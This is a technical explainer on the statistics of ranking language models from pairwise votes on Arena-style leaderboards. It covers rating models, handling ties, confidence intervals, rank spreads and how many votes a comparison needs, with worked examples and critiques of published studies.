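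The sample program in the announcement loads about 140,000 public votes from 2025 and prints the top ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with 1,124, and OpenAI's o3 is fourth with 1,079, so the rating model predicts that Gemini would win 56% of the votes between them. Outsiders can run the same code, but only on the votes that Arena releases.

Since July 2025, Arena has also given less weight to votes from more common kinds of battle. New models have fewer votes than old ones, and retired models can't get any more. *Chatbot Arena* explains that dividing each vote by the probability of drawing its pair gives the scores that would result if all pairs were equally likely.

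Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with 60% of the votes, but A and C meet 1,000 times and the other pairs 100 times each. Without weights, the A–C votes dominate the fit, which puts A only 37 points above B. With weights, each pair counts equally and the gap is 47 points, the same as if every pair had 100 votes. The weights matter only to the extent that one score per model fails to fit the votes. They would have changed nothing if A had beaten C 69% of the time, the rate implied by the other two results.

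Arena states that its scores remain unbiased however it sets the sampling probabilities. This can be true only for pairs that have some chance of being sampled, because weighting can't replace missing votes, and many pairs on a board of 427 models have no votes. Weighting also adds noise. In the example, five lucky wins among the 100 votes between A and B count as much as 50 among the 1,000 between A and C. When Arena introduced the weights, its confidence intervals widened and more models shared a rank.

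### Studies that compare rating systems

Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) ran the first detailed test of Elo on language models in *Elo Uncovered*. They simulated votes with known win probabilities, then calculated Elo ratings from a single ordering of the votes and from the average of 100 shuffled orderings. In one simulation, models A, B and C all started at 1,400, A beat B 75% of the time, and B beat C 51% of the time. The last row of the table shows the Bradley–Terry ratings calculated from those two percentages.

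| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo, K = 1, one order | 1,502 | 1,337 | 1,360 |
| Elo, K = 1, average of 100 orders | 1,496 | 1,343 | 1,361 |
| Elo, K = 16, one order | 1,509 | 1,379 | 1,312 |
| Elo, K = 16, average of 100 orders | 1,526 | 1,341 | 1,333 |
| Bradley–Terry, from the true win rates | 1,530 | 1,339 | 1,332 |

With K at 16, processing the votes in a single order exaggerated B's lead over C from 7 points to 67, and averaging over shuffled orders reduced it to 8. With K at 1, both the single-order and averaged ratings put C ahead of B. Ratings change so slowly at that setting that C's was still falling from 1,400 when the votes ended, and shuffling can't correct for that.

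Boubdir and colleagues recommended averaging ratings over at least 100 orderings of the votes, with a small K for close models and a larger one for clear differences. They saw a similar pattern in human votes on 400 prompts. Ratings were steady for two models that split the votes 64:36, but ratings for two that split them 51:49 were volatile until they were averaged over shuffled orderings. Even a steady rating can be wrong. The standard error of a win rate from 400 votes is 2.5 percentage points, so we can't tell from a 51:49 split which model is better, however the ratings are calculated.

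*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared Elo and Bradley–Terry with Glicko and a Markov chain method. Glicko, a successor to Elo, stores an uncertainty, called the rating deviation, with each rating. Suppose a new model with a deviation of 350 points beats an equally rated, established model with a deviation of 50. Under Glicko, the new model gains about 175 points and its deviation falls to about 248, while the established model loses only 5 points. Elo would move both ratings by the same amount. In the Markov chain method, imaginary voters move from model to model, usually towards the winner of a past comparison, and the method ranks models by how many voters end up at each.

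The researchers used two sets of votes. The Arena set had 244,978 comparisons among 57 models, spread unevenly, with 954 to 30,416 per model. The SLAM set had 2,858 comparisons among 11 models, with 501 to 529 per model. In one test, the researchers took every trio in which one model beat a second, which beat a third, and checked how often the final ranking kept that order. In another, they fitted each system to 75% of the votes and predicted the number of wins in the rest. The F1 score in the table measures how well predicted wins matched actual wins, with 1 as a perfect score.

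| System | Trios kept in order, Arena | Trios kept in order, SLAM | F1, Arena | F1, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Bradley–Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Daynauth and colleagues recommend Glicko for large, uneven sets of votes and Bradley–Terry for most others, and advise against Elo altogether. Their results support this only in part. Elo made the best predictions on the uneven Arena votes, and the case against it rests on how much its results changed with K and the order of the votes. Glicko was steadier when its settings changed, but it kept far fewer Arena trios in order than Bradley–Terry did.

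Two of the findings are also hard to explain. The study reports that Bradley–Terry overestimated GPT-4 Turbo because that model won so often. Yet an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit exactly matches each model's total wins on the votes used for fitting, and a random quarter of the votes should give similar results. The reported overestimate may come from how the study handled ties or scored its predictions. The study also reports that two Elo runs, each with 10,000 shuffles and K at 25, ranked the same two models in opposite orders, with gaps of roughly 14 points. An average over 10,000 shuffles should be accurate to within a point or two, so the published ratings were probably not simple averages.

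Tang and colleagues used a larger set of Arena votes, 1.49 million among 129 models, to test how well each system predicted the next vote from the ones before it. They measured the error with log loss, where lower is better and always predicting 50% scores 0.693. Elo scored 0.6607, Glicko 0.6602, and the past win rate of each pair 0.6619. Glicko's advantage on these uneven votes was tiny, though the test didn't include a Bradley–Terry fit to all past votes. The researchers also found that the votes departed from the Bradley–Terry model by more than chance would explain (p = 0.001), so a single score per model is only an approximation under any of these systems.

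When votes are plentiful, the systems predict about equally well, so the choice between them can rest on practical grounds. Bradley–Terry suits a stored set of votes on models that don't change, because it needs no K and anyone who refits it to the same votes gets the same ratings. That is why *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) added it to an Elo ranking. Glicko or Elo makes more sense when the competitors change, as when a developer updates a hosted assistant without renaming it.

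## Ties inside a rating model

The Bradley–Terry model has only two outcomes, so anyone fitting it to votes that include ties has to decide how to handle them. The simplest option is to drop them. *Polyrating* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) instead follows Arena and counts each tie as half a win for each model. A third option is to extend Bradley–Terry to predict ties as well as wins. The two standard extensions are Rao–Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970).

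### Four fits to one pair

Suppose A and B meet 100 times. A wins 39, B wins 26, and 35 are ties.

**Ties dropped.** A's odds are 39/26 = 1.5, so the gap is 400 × log₁₀ 1.5, or 70 points.

**Half-wins.** Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives A 39 + 17.5 = 56.5 wins and B 43.5, so the odds are 1.30 and the gap is 45 points. Software that accepts only wins and losses gives the same result if the analyst enters each tie as one win for A and one for B, both at half weight. At full weight, every tie would count twice and the gap would shrink to 34 points.

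**Rao–Kupper.** This model assumes that a judge calls a tie when the difference she perceives is below a threshold. With π_A and π_B for the strengths and θ, which is at least 1, for the threshold:

P(A wins) = π_A / (π_A + θπ_B)

P(B wins) = π_B / (π_B + θπ_A)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) × P(A wins) × P(B wins)

If θ is 1, ties never happen and the Bradley–Terry model returns. To fit the pair:

1. Compare A's wins with all other votes: 39/61 = 0.639. In the model this equals (π_A/π_B)/θ.
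2. Do the same for B: 26/74 = 0.351, which equals (π_B/π_A)/θ.
3. Divide the first figure by the second. The thresholds cancel and leave (π_A/π_B)² = 1.82, so A's strength is 1.349 times B's, a gap of 52 points.
4. Multiply the two figures to get 1/θ² = 0.225, so θ is 2.11. On the Elo scale that is a threshold of 130 points.

As a check, (2.11² − 1) × 0.39 × 0.26 is 0.35, the observed tie rate.

**Davidson.** This model gives ties a propensity of their own, ν, and has no threshold. The three outcomes have probabilities in the proportions

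A wins : B wins : tie = π_A : π_B : ν√(π_A π_B)

The ratio of A's wins to B's is π_A/π_B, which is again 1.5, so the gap is 70 points. The tie propensity ν is 35/√(39 × 26), or 1.10, so two equal models would tie ν/(2 + ν) of the time, or 35.5%.

### Why the gap changes size

Each gap implies a win rate for A in a contest without ties, and so a way to divide the 35 ties between the models.

| Treatment | Gap | A's win rate without ties | Ties to A | Ties to B |
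|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-wins | 45 points | 56.5% | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Rao–Kupper | 52 points | 57.4% | 18.4 | 16.6 |
| Davidson | 70 points | 60% | 21 | 14 |
| Ties dropped | 70 points | 60% | 21 | 14 |

None of the four ways of handling ties can put B ahead, because they all treat the two models symmetrically and A has more wins. They differ only in how much the ties shrink A's lead. Counting each tie as half a win shrinks a small lead by a fraction roughly equal to the tie rate, as it does with win rates. The same votes can therefore produce a 45-point lead on a leaderboard that counts ties as half-wins and a 70-point lead on one that drops them.

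The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models also predict different splits among undecided judges if they had to choose. Under Rao–Kupper, they would split about 53 to 47 for A, because small perceived differences still tend to favour the better model. Davidson's model assumes that removing one option leaves the odds between the others unchanged, so the undecided judges would split 60 to 40, like the decided ones.

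OpenAI reported "no ties" win rates of 37.1%, 61.0% and 67.6% for the three models on GDPval, without explaining how it got them. These figures may offer a small test of the Rao–Kupper and Davidson formulas. Applied to the same models' wins, losses and ties, the Rao–Kupper formulas give 37.1%, 60.9% and 67.4%, while Davidson's give 36.7%, 63.1% and 69.8%. If the graders had to pick a winner, they behaved almost exactly as the Rao–Kupper threshold model predicts. But OpenAI could also have calculated the figures with a similar formula, in which case the match would not be evidence of how the graders behaved.

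### Why Davidson's fit uses wins plus half the ties

To fit Davidson's model, the analyst finds the strengths that make the full set of votes most probable. Each win for A contributes a factor of A's strength, π_A, to that probability, and each tie contributes a factor of √π_A, so π_A is raised to the power of A's wins plus half its ties. The only other vote counts that affect the fit are the total number of ties and the number of times each pair met. In the best fit, the expected value of each model's wins plus half its ties equals the actual value, and the same is true of the total number of ties.

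Linacre (1995), in *Paired comparisons with ties*, gives a version that makes the half easier to see. Loss, tie and win are three rungs of a ladder, and the difference between the models shifts the odds by the same amount at each step:

ln[P(win)/P(tie)] = d − T

ln[P(tie)/P(loss)] = d + T

A tie is one step above a loss and a win is two, so a tie is worth half a win. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives Davidson's rule, under which the chance of a tie is a constant times the square root of P(win) × P(loss). The constant is e^T, which for A and B is 1.10, the same value as ν. Adding the equations gives 2d = ln 1.5, so d is 0.203. Linacre presents this model as an alternative to Davidson's, but the two differ only in the scale of their scores.

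From the same score of 56.5 for A, Davidson's model gives a rating gap of 70 points, while the half-wins method gives 45. In Davidson's model about a third of the votes are ties, which always split evenly, so the gap affects the score only through the other votes. A 45-point gap would therefore give A an expected score of 54.2, and reaching 56.5 takes a gap of 70 points.

When only two models are compared, Davidson's model gives the same rating gap as dropping the ties. This no longer holds when several pairs share one tie parameter, ν. Suppose X has 60 wins, 40 losses and 900 ties against a baseline, and Y has 550 wins, 450 losses and no ties against the same baseline.

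| Treatment | X's lead over the baseline | Y's lead over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Ties dropped | 70 points | 35 points |
| Half-wins | 7 points | 35 points |
| Davidson, one shared ν | 13 points | 64 points |

Davidson's model and half-wins now both rank Y higher. The two methods always give the same order when every pair meets equally often, because both then rank models by wins plus half the ties. If each pair had its own ν, the ties would give no information about the scores, so the result would be the same as dropping them.

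### Letting the threshold vary by pair

A rating model with a single threshold predicts the same tie rate for all equally matched pairs. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 1,374,996 Arena votes among 129 language models, where 20.4% of the votes were ties. The standard Rao–Kupper and Davidson models missed the tie figures by more than 10%.

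A separate threshold for each of the 3,455 pairs that had met would fit the ties perfectly but would mostly memorise them. Ameli and colleagues instead gave each model a short list of k numbers and built each pair's threshold from the two lists:

η_ij = g_i · φ_j + g_j · φ_i

Here η is the logarithm of θ, g_i is the fitted list for model i, and φ_i is a list of constants fixed in advance. Each dot means multiplying two lists item by item and adding the results. A larger k allows more varied thresholds. The table shows the typical error in the predicted number of ties per pair under Rao–Kupper, with more weight on pairs with more votes. The last column comes from a separate run that fitted the model to 90% of the votes and predicted the rest, so its errors can't be compared with those in the column before it.

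| Tie thresholds | Parameters | Error on the votes used for fitting | Error on held-out votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for all pairs | 130 | 103.5 | 67.4 |
| k = 1 | 258 | 99.2 | 74.3 |
| k = 10 | 1,419 | 23.1 | 32.1 |
| k = 20 | 2,709 | 16.8 | 66.4 |

With k at 10, the error on held-out votes fell by half. The model clearly overfit with k at 20, as the error returned to its starting level while the fit to the original votes kept improving. Davidson's model improved similarly, with its error falling from 70.0 with one propensity to 31.4 with k at 10.

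The gain seems to come mainly from pairs with many votes. When every pair counts equally, Rao–Kupper's held-out error was 3.16 with one threshold and 3.17 with k = 10. The paper's claim that errors on ties fell by "two orders of magnitude" fits the results for each AI model's overall tie rate, measured on the votes used to fit the rating model. Even on those votes, the error for individual pairs fell only about sixfold.

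Better predictions of ties barely changed the ranking. Ameli and colleagues compared 30 versions of the rating model, including Bradley–Terry with ties dropped and with ties counted as half-wins. The rank correlation between any two versions was at least 0.96, so they put about 98% or more of model pairs in the same order. Most of the changes in rank were among lower-ranked models.

Dekoninck and colleagues also found little reason to replace half-wins. They fitted several rating models to Arena votes and tested the models' predictions on other votes, splitting each predicted tie evenly between the two sides. Davidson's model did almost exactly as well as half-wins, and Rao–Kupper did worse. That test favours Davidson's model because its fit matches wins plus half the ties, which is also what the test scores. The test doesn't measure how well either model predicts ties.

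### Skipping ties altogether

All the methods that keep ties treat a tie as evidence that two models are close in ability. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned this in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* and suggested that ties mostly reflect the prompt. If a question is very easy, a strong model and a weak one will both answer it correctly, and the tie will wrongly pull their ratings together.

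They tested the idea on three sets of Arena votes: 106,000 on text chat, 24,000 on web search and 30,000 on questions about images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were ties. They used four rating systems: Elo, Glicko-2, an online version of Bradley–Terry, and TrueSkill. Each system went through the votes in chronological order, predicting a win, a loss or a tie from the current ratings before updating them. It predicted a tie when the two models' chances of winning differed by less than a set margin.

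Tang, Zhang and colleagues compared rating systems that updated after every vote with the same systems when they skipped updates after ties but still predicted them. They chose the margin on the first 5% of votes, using the ratings that included ties, so the choice didn't favour skipping. As a control, they skipped the same number of updates at random.

| System | Change in accuracy, skipping ties | Change in accuracy, skipping random votes |
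|---|---|---|
| Elo | +3.0% | −0.1% |
| Bradley–Terry (online) | +1.1% | −0.1% |
| Glicko-2 | +0.7% | −0.1% |
| TrueSkill | +0.5% | 0.0% |

These are relative changes, averaged over the three sets and over accuracy on all votes and on decisive votes. The largest gain was for Elo on the image votes, where overall accuracy rose from 42.8% to 45.1%. Skipping ties helped in 11 of the 12 combinations of system and data. The exception was TrueSkill on the image votes, where accuracy rose overall but fell slightly on decisive votes. Skipping ties also improved predictions of ties for any choice of margin.

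The result is consistent, but it may reflect sequential updating more than ties themselves. When K is fixed, every update reduces the influence of earlier votes, including updates for ties. Suppose two models have the 39–26–35 record from the first example and K is 32. If ties count as half-wins, the rating gap fluctuates around 45 points, typically by about 60, and the better model is ahead about 78% of the time. If the system skips ties, the gap fluctuates around 70 points, typically by about 75, and the better model is ahead about 83% of the time. Skipping random votes wouldn't help in this way, because ties would still make up the same share of the updates, so the control doesn't rule out this explanation.

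This would also explain why Glicko-2 and TrueSkill gained least, since their updates shrink as a rating becomes more certain. A Bradley–Terry model is fitted to all the votes at once, so older votes don't lose influence. For a single pair, dropping ties and counting them as half-wins also give equally strong evidence of which model is better. The experiment is therefore a good reason to try skipping ties in a live Elo system, but a weaker reason to try it on a leaderboard that refits all its votes.

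### What makes voters call a tie

To see which prompts produce ties, Tang, Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 text prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts as on other prompts, and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The most subjective prompts produced fewer ties than average, and the ratings in between made no clear difference.

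The gap between the models' ratings had little effect on how often votes were ties. The researchers sorted all 106,000 votes by the size of the gap, and the tie rate barely changed until the tenth of votes with the widest gaps, where ties were only 4% to 11% less likely.

Lee reports an apparently opposite result, that closer pairs tied more. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, the tie rate had a correlation of −0.575 with the preference margin. The median tie rate was 11.4%, and 21.1% among pairs with a margin of 10 points or less. Other studies of Arena votes found tie rates well above Lee's 11.4% median.

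| Study | Tie rate | Does it include "both bad"? |
|---|---|---|
| Lee | 11.4% (median pair) | Not stated |
| Ameli and colleagues | 20.4% | Probably not |
| Fradkin and colleagues | 17%, or 32% with "both bad" | Reported separately |
| Tang, Zhang and colleagues | 30–40% | Probably |
| Bakshi and colleagues | 35% for unrelated models | Yes |

The last row comes from *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1,799,991 votes and ran its tie model both with all ties and with plain ties only.

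"Both bad" votes explain much of the spread. Ameli and colleagues define a tie as two models judged to perform equally, which would exclude those votes. But in conference slides for the same work, Stoica, Mahoney and colleagues (2025) report that ties make up "over a third" of Arena's data. The vote counts support this. The set with 20.4% ties contains about 1.09 million decisive votes, and the set that Bakshi and colleagues used contains at least 1.14 million. Both cover 129 models up to the late summer of 2024, but the larger set has 425,000 more votes, so most of the extra votes were probably not decisive. The data from Fradkin and colleagues also fit this explanation, because plain ties make up 20% of their votes once "both bad" votes are removed.

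The remaining difference between 20% and Lee's 11.4% probably comes from the choice of pairs. Only 34 pairs had 200 decisive votes, and most were lopsided. In the median pair, the better model won 82% of the decisive votes, a gap of about 265 points. Lopsided pairs tie less often, and the 21.1% for Lee's close pairs is almost the same as Ameli and colleagues' overall rate. Lee doesn't say whether the Arena tie rate includes "both bad", but if it did, 11.4% would be very hard to reconcile with the other studies.

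The disagreement about closeness is also smaller than it looks. With the ν of 1.10 from the first example, Davidson's model predicts a tie rate of 35.5% for equal models, 34.5% at a gap of 100 points, 32% at 200 and 24% at 400. Between 0 and 200 points the rate falls by only a tenth, about as much as in the widest-gap votes that Tang, Zhang and colleagues examined. This comparison is rough because they report gaps as percentiles, without the points. But a standard tie model predicts a nearly constant tie rate unless the gaps are large, as they were for most of Lee's pairs.

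However, Lee's drop is steeper than either tie model predicts. If we set each model to give 21.1% ties for an even match, Davidson's predicts about 17% for the median pair and Rao–Kupper just under 15%, but the actual figure was 11.4%. The sample has only six close pairs, so the difference could easily be chance.

Counting "both bad" as a tie may also hide part of the link between ties and closeness in rating. Two equally rated models will often both fail if they are weak but seldom if they are strong, so the combined tie rate depends on how good the models are as well as how close. The same problem affects the result on easy prompts. A plain tie on an easy question and a "both bad" on a hard one have opposite causes, and adding them together could hide a rise in "both bad" votes on hard prompts.

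Similar answers also lead to ties. Bakshi and colleagues found that pairs of models with more similar wording tied more often, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.43, and that related models tied more often than unrelated models whose scores were similarly close. This fits the finding on objective prompts, where two correct answers may be nearly identical.

Together, the studies suggest that ties are weak evidence that two models are close. In Davidson's model with a ν of 1.10, a tie is only 1.1 times as probable between equal models as between models 200 points apart. By comparison, a model is 1.6 times as likely to win when it is 200 points stronger than its opponent as when the two are equal. It therefore takes many ties to establish that two models are close, and ties that come mostly from easy prompts may show only that the prompts were easy.

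### Choosing a treatment

Counting a tie as half a win for each side is a reasonable default for a public leaderboard that mainly ranks models. It keeps every vote and needs no extra parameter, and more elaborate rating models change few ranks. The win rate that readers calculate from a rating gap is then wins plus half the ties. Estimating how often A wins when voters pick a winner requires dropping the ties, because counting them as half-wins pulls the estimate toward 50%.

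A developer who wants to predict how many users will notice a switch to a cheaper AI model needs a model of ties. Davidson's is easier to fit and explain. Rao–Kupper makes more sense if voters seem to declare ties when they have faint preferences, and its threshold can be used to predict what they would choose if ties weren't allowed, which follow-up questions can test. With a large set of votes, the threshold or tie propensity is worth varying between AI models, provided that the amount of variation is chosen using held-out votes.

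Combining votes from different formats can distort ratings. If users skipped the comparisons Arena shows in ordinary chats whenever they would have called a tie, the same two models would be 70 points apart in those votes and 45 points apart in ordinary battles with ties counted as half-wins. A single fit to both sets of votes would put a model further from its rivals just because more of its votes came from chats.

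Analysts need to decide separately how to treat "both bad" votes, however they handle other ties. If these votes count as half-wins, they pull two models' ratings together as strongly as a tie between two excellent answers does. Fitting the ratings with and without these votes takes little effort and shows which models' positions depend on them.

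## How certain a ranking is and how many votes it needs

Ratings would be slightly different if other people had voted or the same people had typed other prompts. Leaderboards show this uncertainty as a confidence interval next to each rating. In late November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text leaderboard with 1,527 ± 10, a 95% interval from 1,517 to 1,537. Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,520 ± 5, and most of its interval lies inside Carbon's.

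### Where a confidence interval comes from

The bootstrap imitates collecting the votes again. Suppose A has won 60 of 100 votes against B, which puts it 70 points ahead.

1. Draw 100 votes at random from the 100, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some votes appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the rating gap from this new set. One draw might give A 57 wins and a gap of 49 points, and the next 64 wins and 100 points.
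3. Repeat this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the gaps is the confidence interval.

A formula gives nearly the same answer without resampling. It multiplies the standard error of the win rate by the number of Elo points that each unit of win rate is worth:

standard error of the gap = 173.7 / √[n p(1 − p)]

If A wins 60% of 100 votes (p = 0.6, n = 100), the standard error of the Elo gap is 35 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 140. A hundred votes are barely enough to show that A is better, and the size of its lead remains very uncertain.

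With many models, the same calculation uses a matrix in which each pair of models contributes its number of votes times p(1 − p). Inverting the matrix gives a variance for each rating. The sample output published with LMArena's ranking code lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1,124.07 with a variance of 10.85. The square root of the variance is 3.29, and 1.96 times that is 6.46, which gives the printed interval of 1,117.61 to 1,130.53.

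For a model that wins about half its n votes against opponents with well-established ratings, the interval is roughly ±680/√n points. This gives ±10 for Carbon, with 4,255 votes, and ±4 for Argon, with 28,856. Arena printed ±10 and ±5. Halving an interval takes four times as many votes.

Dropping ties widens the intervals and the gaps between models by similar proportions, as it does with win rates. Arena's version of the leaderboard without ties used about a quarter fewer votes. Carbon's interval grew from ±10 to ±13, and its lead over Claude Fable 5.1 grew from 24 points to 30.

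### What the interval leaves out

The interval covers only random variation in which votes arrived, and it assumes that votes are independent draws from an unchanging population. Suppose programmers prefer A to B 55% of the time and other users do so 45% of the time. If half the voters are programmers, the models have equal ratings. If the share of programmers rises to three-quarters, A wins 52.5% of votes and leads by 17 Elo points, though neither model has changed. With enough votes, the interval around each result would be narrow enough to exclude the other.

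An influence that all votes share also limits how much adding votes can help. If every pair of votes has a correlation of ρ, then by the same formula as for repeated votes on one prompt, the votes can never be equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.001, even a million votes are equivalent to fewer than 1,000 independent ones, and an interval that accounts for the correlation can't be narrower than about ±22 points.

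Lee looked for correlation among Arena votes on the same prompt and found almost none. But more than 99.9% of prompts appeared only once for a given pair of models, so few votes could have been correlated in this way. The check didn't cover correlation among votes by the same person.

Votes cast before a model's release may also differ from later ones. Since September 2025, Arena has marked models "preliminary" if it first tested them anonymously, and it removes the mark once they receive enough new votes after their public release.

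Arena's intervals have held up reasonably well over a few months. The ratings of all eight models at the top of the text leaderboard in early September 2026 were still inside their September intervals on 22 November. This is a weak test, because the November ratings reuse the September votes.

### Arena's rank spread

Ranks are less stable than ratings when many models are close together. Muse Spark 1.2 fell from fifth place to fifteenth between those two dates, although its rating fell by only 6 points. Seven new models entered above it, and three models it had narrowly led moved ahead of it.

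The rank spread that LMArena introduced in November 2025 comes from two counts. If model m has an interval from L_m to U_m, and j stands for any other model:

best rank of m = 1 + number of models j with L_j > U_m

worst rank of m = 1 + number of models j with U_j > L_m

The best rank for a model m counts only the models that would still be rated above it if m's rating were at the top of its interval and theirs were at the bottom. The worst rank counts every model that would be rated above m if m's rating were at the bottom of its interval and theirs were at the top.

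*AI大模型周榜* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家's weekly report on Arena's rankings, gives the scores and intervals for 23–29 November. The rank spreads below follow from those scores and intervals.

| Model | Score | Interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 ± 10 | 1,517–1,537 | 1–4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 ± 5 | 1,515–1,525 | 1–4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,512 ± 8 | 1,504–1,520 | 1–10 |
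| Muse Wonder | 1,512 ± 6 | 1,506–1,518 | 1–8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 ± 6 | 1,501–1,513 | 3–12 |

Carbon's best rank is 1 because no other model's interval starts above 1,537, the top of Carbon's interval. Its worst rank is 4 because three models (Argon, Neon and Muse Wonder) have intervals that end above 1,517, the bottom of Carbon's interval. Opus 5.5's worst rank also depends on the models in eleventh and twelfth place, whose intervals here come from a table a few days older.

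Rank spreads calculated from rounded scores can be off by a place or two. In that older table, Arena listed Argon's spread as 1–3, but the rounded scores give 1–2 because Argon's lower limit and Muse Wonder's upper limit both round to 1,517.

Before the change, LMArena showed only the best rank in a model's spread, which favored models with few votes. In the same older table, Kimi K3 has a score of 1,487 ± 4 and a rank spread of 11–32, while the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro has a score of 1,485 ± 10 and a spread of 9–50. The old method would have listed K3.1 Pro ninth and K3 eleventh, although K3 had the higher score and ten times as many votes.

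Rank spreads are much wider in categories with few votes. In one such category, the top model had 1,022 votes and a score of 1,544 ± 19, and Arena gave it a rank spread of 1–13.

LMArena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which can happen even when the votes clearly separate them. Argon's whole interval is above Opus 5.5's, and the 13-point gap is 3.3 standard errors, yet their spreads of 1–4 and 3–12 overlap. Neon and Muse Wonder could each be above Argon or below Opus 5.5, so Argon's worst rank is calculated with both models above it, while Opus 5.5's best rank is calculated with both below it.

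### Why overlapping intervals can hide a difference

Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the ratings is statistically significant. For the intervals to just touch, Carbon's rating would have to be too high by its full margin of error while Muse Wonder's was too low by its full margin. Both errors are unlikely to be that large, and in those directions, at once. If the errors are unrelated, their squares add:

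margin of error of the gap = √(10² + 6²) = 11.7 points

Carbon's lead over Muse Wonder is therefore 15 ± 11.7 points. That interval excludes zero, although the models' own intervals overlap.

| Carbon's lead over | Gap and margin of error | Do the models' intervals overlap? | Does the gap's interval exclude zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 7 ± 11.2 | Yes | No |
| Neon | 15 ± 12.8 | Yes | Yes |
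| Muse Wonder | 15 ± 11.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 5.5 | 20 ± 11.7 | No | Yes |

The errors in two ratings may be related, however. On a board with only two models and an average fixed at 1,500, A's rating is 5 points too high whenever B's is 5 points too low, so the gap is off by 10. On a board where one model has a fixed rating, an error in that model's results shifts all the others together and cancels out of the gaps between them. The exact formula allows for both:

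variance of the gap = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance comes from the same inverted matrix as the variances. With the bootstrap, one can simply record the gap between A and B in each resample and take the middle 95% of those gaps. Readers with only the published intervals can approximate the result with the square-root rule, which should be reasonable when both models have met many opponents.

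Testing many pairs creates false positives. Ten equally good models form 45 pairs, and about two of those would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. If we test Carbon against each of the other nine models in the top ten, its lead over Opus 5.5 remains significant after this correction, but its leads over Neon and Muse Wonder do not. This leaves four candidates for first place, the same four as the rank spreads gave.

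### How many votes to plan for

Lee gives a formula for the number of decisive votes a comparison needs, taken from classical power analysis, the standard way to choose a sample size. Power is the chance that a test detects a difference that exists. With 90% power and the usual 5% significance level:

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

The 2.63 follows from the standard error of a win rate, which is about 0.5/√n near an even match. A result is statistically significant when the observed win rate is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. If the true margin δ were exactly that large, the observed rate would fall below that threshold half the time. For the test to detect the winner 90% of the time, δ must be another 1.28 standard errors larger, for a total of 3.24. Setting δ = 3.24 × 0.5/√n and solving for n gives the formula.

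| True win rate | Rating gap | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 points | 263 |
| 56% | 42 points | 730 |
| 52.9% | 20 points | 3,200 |
| 51.0% | 7 points | 26,000 |
| 50.3% | 2 points | 317,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed. If a quarter of votes are ties, collecting the 730 decisive votes needed for a 56% win rate takes about 970 votes in all. Repeated votes on the same prompts or by the same people raise the number further.

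The last row describes the top of Arena's text leaderboard in early September 2026. IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5 first at 1,507 ± 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 second at 1,505 ± 4. The gap was 2 ± 6.4 points, too uncertain to tell which model was better. Between 18 and 22 November, the text leaderboard gained about 12,600 votes a day. At that pace, with a quarter of votes tied, Arena would have to devote every text vote to this pair for more than a month to tell the two models apart.

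Arena's ratings also use votes from matchups with other models, but it takes more of these votes to measure the gap between two models. If Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 faced only other models with well-established ratings, each would need about 630,000 votes to detect a 2-point gap. That is four times as many votes in total as they would need if they faced each other. In September, Fable 5 had 27,189 votes and Opus 4.6 had 72,099. By late November, after both had received more votes, they were one point apart.

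Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes, and gives the example of a 56% win rate in 50 votes. A pilot that small is a poor guide because its standard error is 7 points. The true rate could easily be 63%, which would need only 156 votes, or 51%, which would need 26,300. It is safer to decide on the smallest difference that would matter and plan for that. A company that would switch models only for a 55% win rate needs about 1,050 decisive votes.

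A comparison with too few votes often shows no significant difference even when one exists. If a model's true win rate is 56%, a test with 500 decisive votes will miss the difference about 23% of the time. A report of no significant difference should therefore include the confidence interval. An observed win rate of 52% from 500 votes has an interval of about 48% to 56%, which rules out a true win rate of 60% but not 55%.

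### Pairs too close for their votes

Six of Lee's 34 Arena pairs (17.6%) had margins of 10 points or less. Their median margin was 7.2 points, which requires 506 votes, slightly more than the 500 that Lee treats as the upper end for a typical Arena pair. Margins of 10 points or less were about as common in a set of image comparisons (14.2%) and much more common in a set of code comparisons (41%).

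These figures come from older votes, and today's leading models are much closer. Among the top fifteen on 22 November, every pair had a predicted win rate below 55%, so all 105 pairs would count as close by Lee's definition. Even the first and fifteenth models, which were furthest apart, would need about 1,100 decisive head-to-head votes. The whole board averaged about 100 votes per possible pair, and these were spread very unevenly.

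Lee tested a two-stage method for saving votes by concentrating them on the prompts where two models differ most. It first collects a few votes on each type of prompt, then gives the rest of the budget to the types with the clearest preferences. The method helps only if a few types account for most of the difference between the models. Lee proved that when the difference is spread thinly over many types, no allocation does substantially better in the worst case than giving each type its normal share.

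Lee then replayed existing votes under both methods. On Arena votes, the two-stage method didn't improve the chance of detecting a difference on average, and sometimes reduced it. On MT-Bench, which has 80 fixed questions with several votes on each, it raised the average chance across 15 pairs from 6.7% to 8.1%, and most of the gain came from a few pairs.

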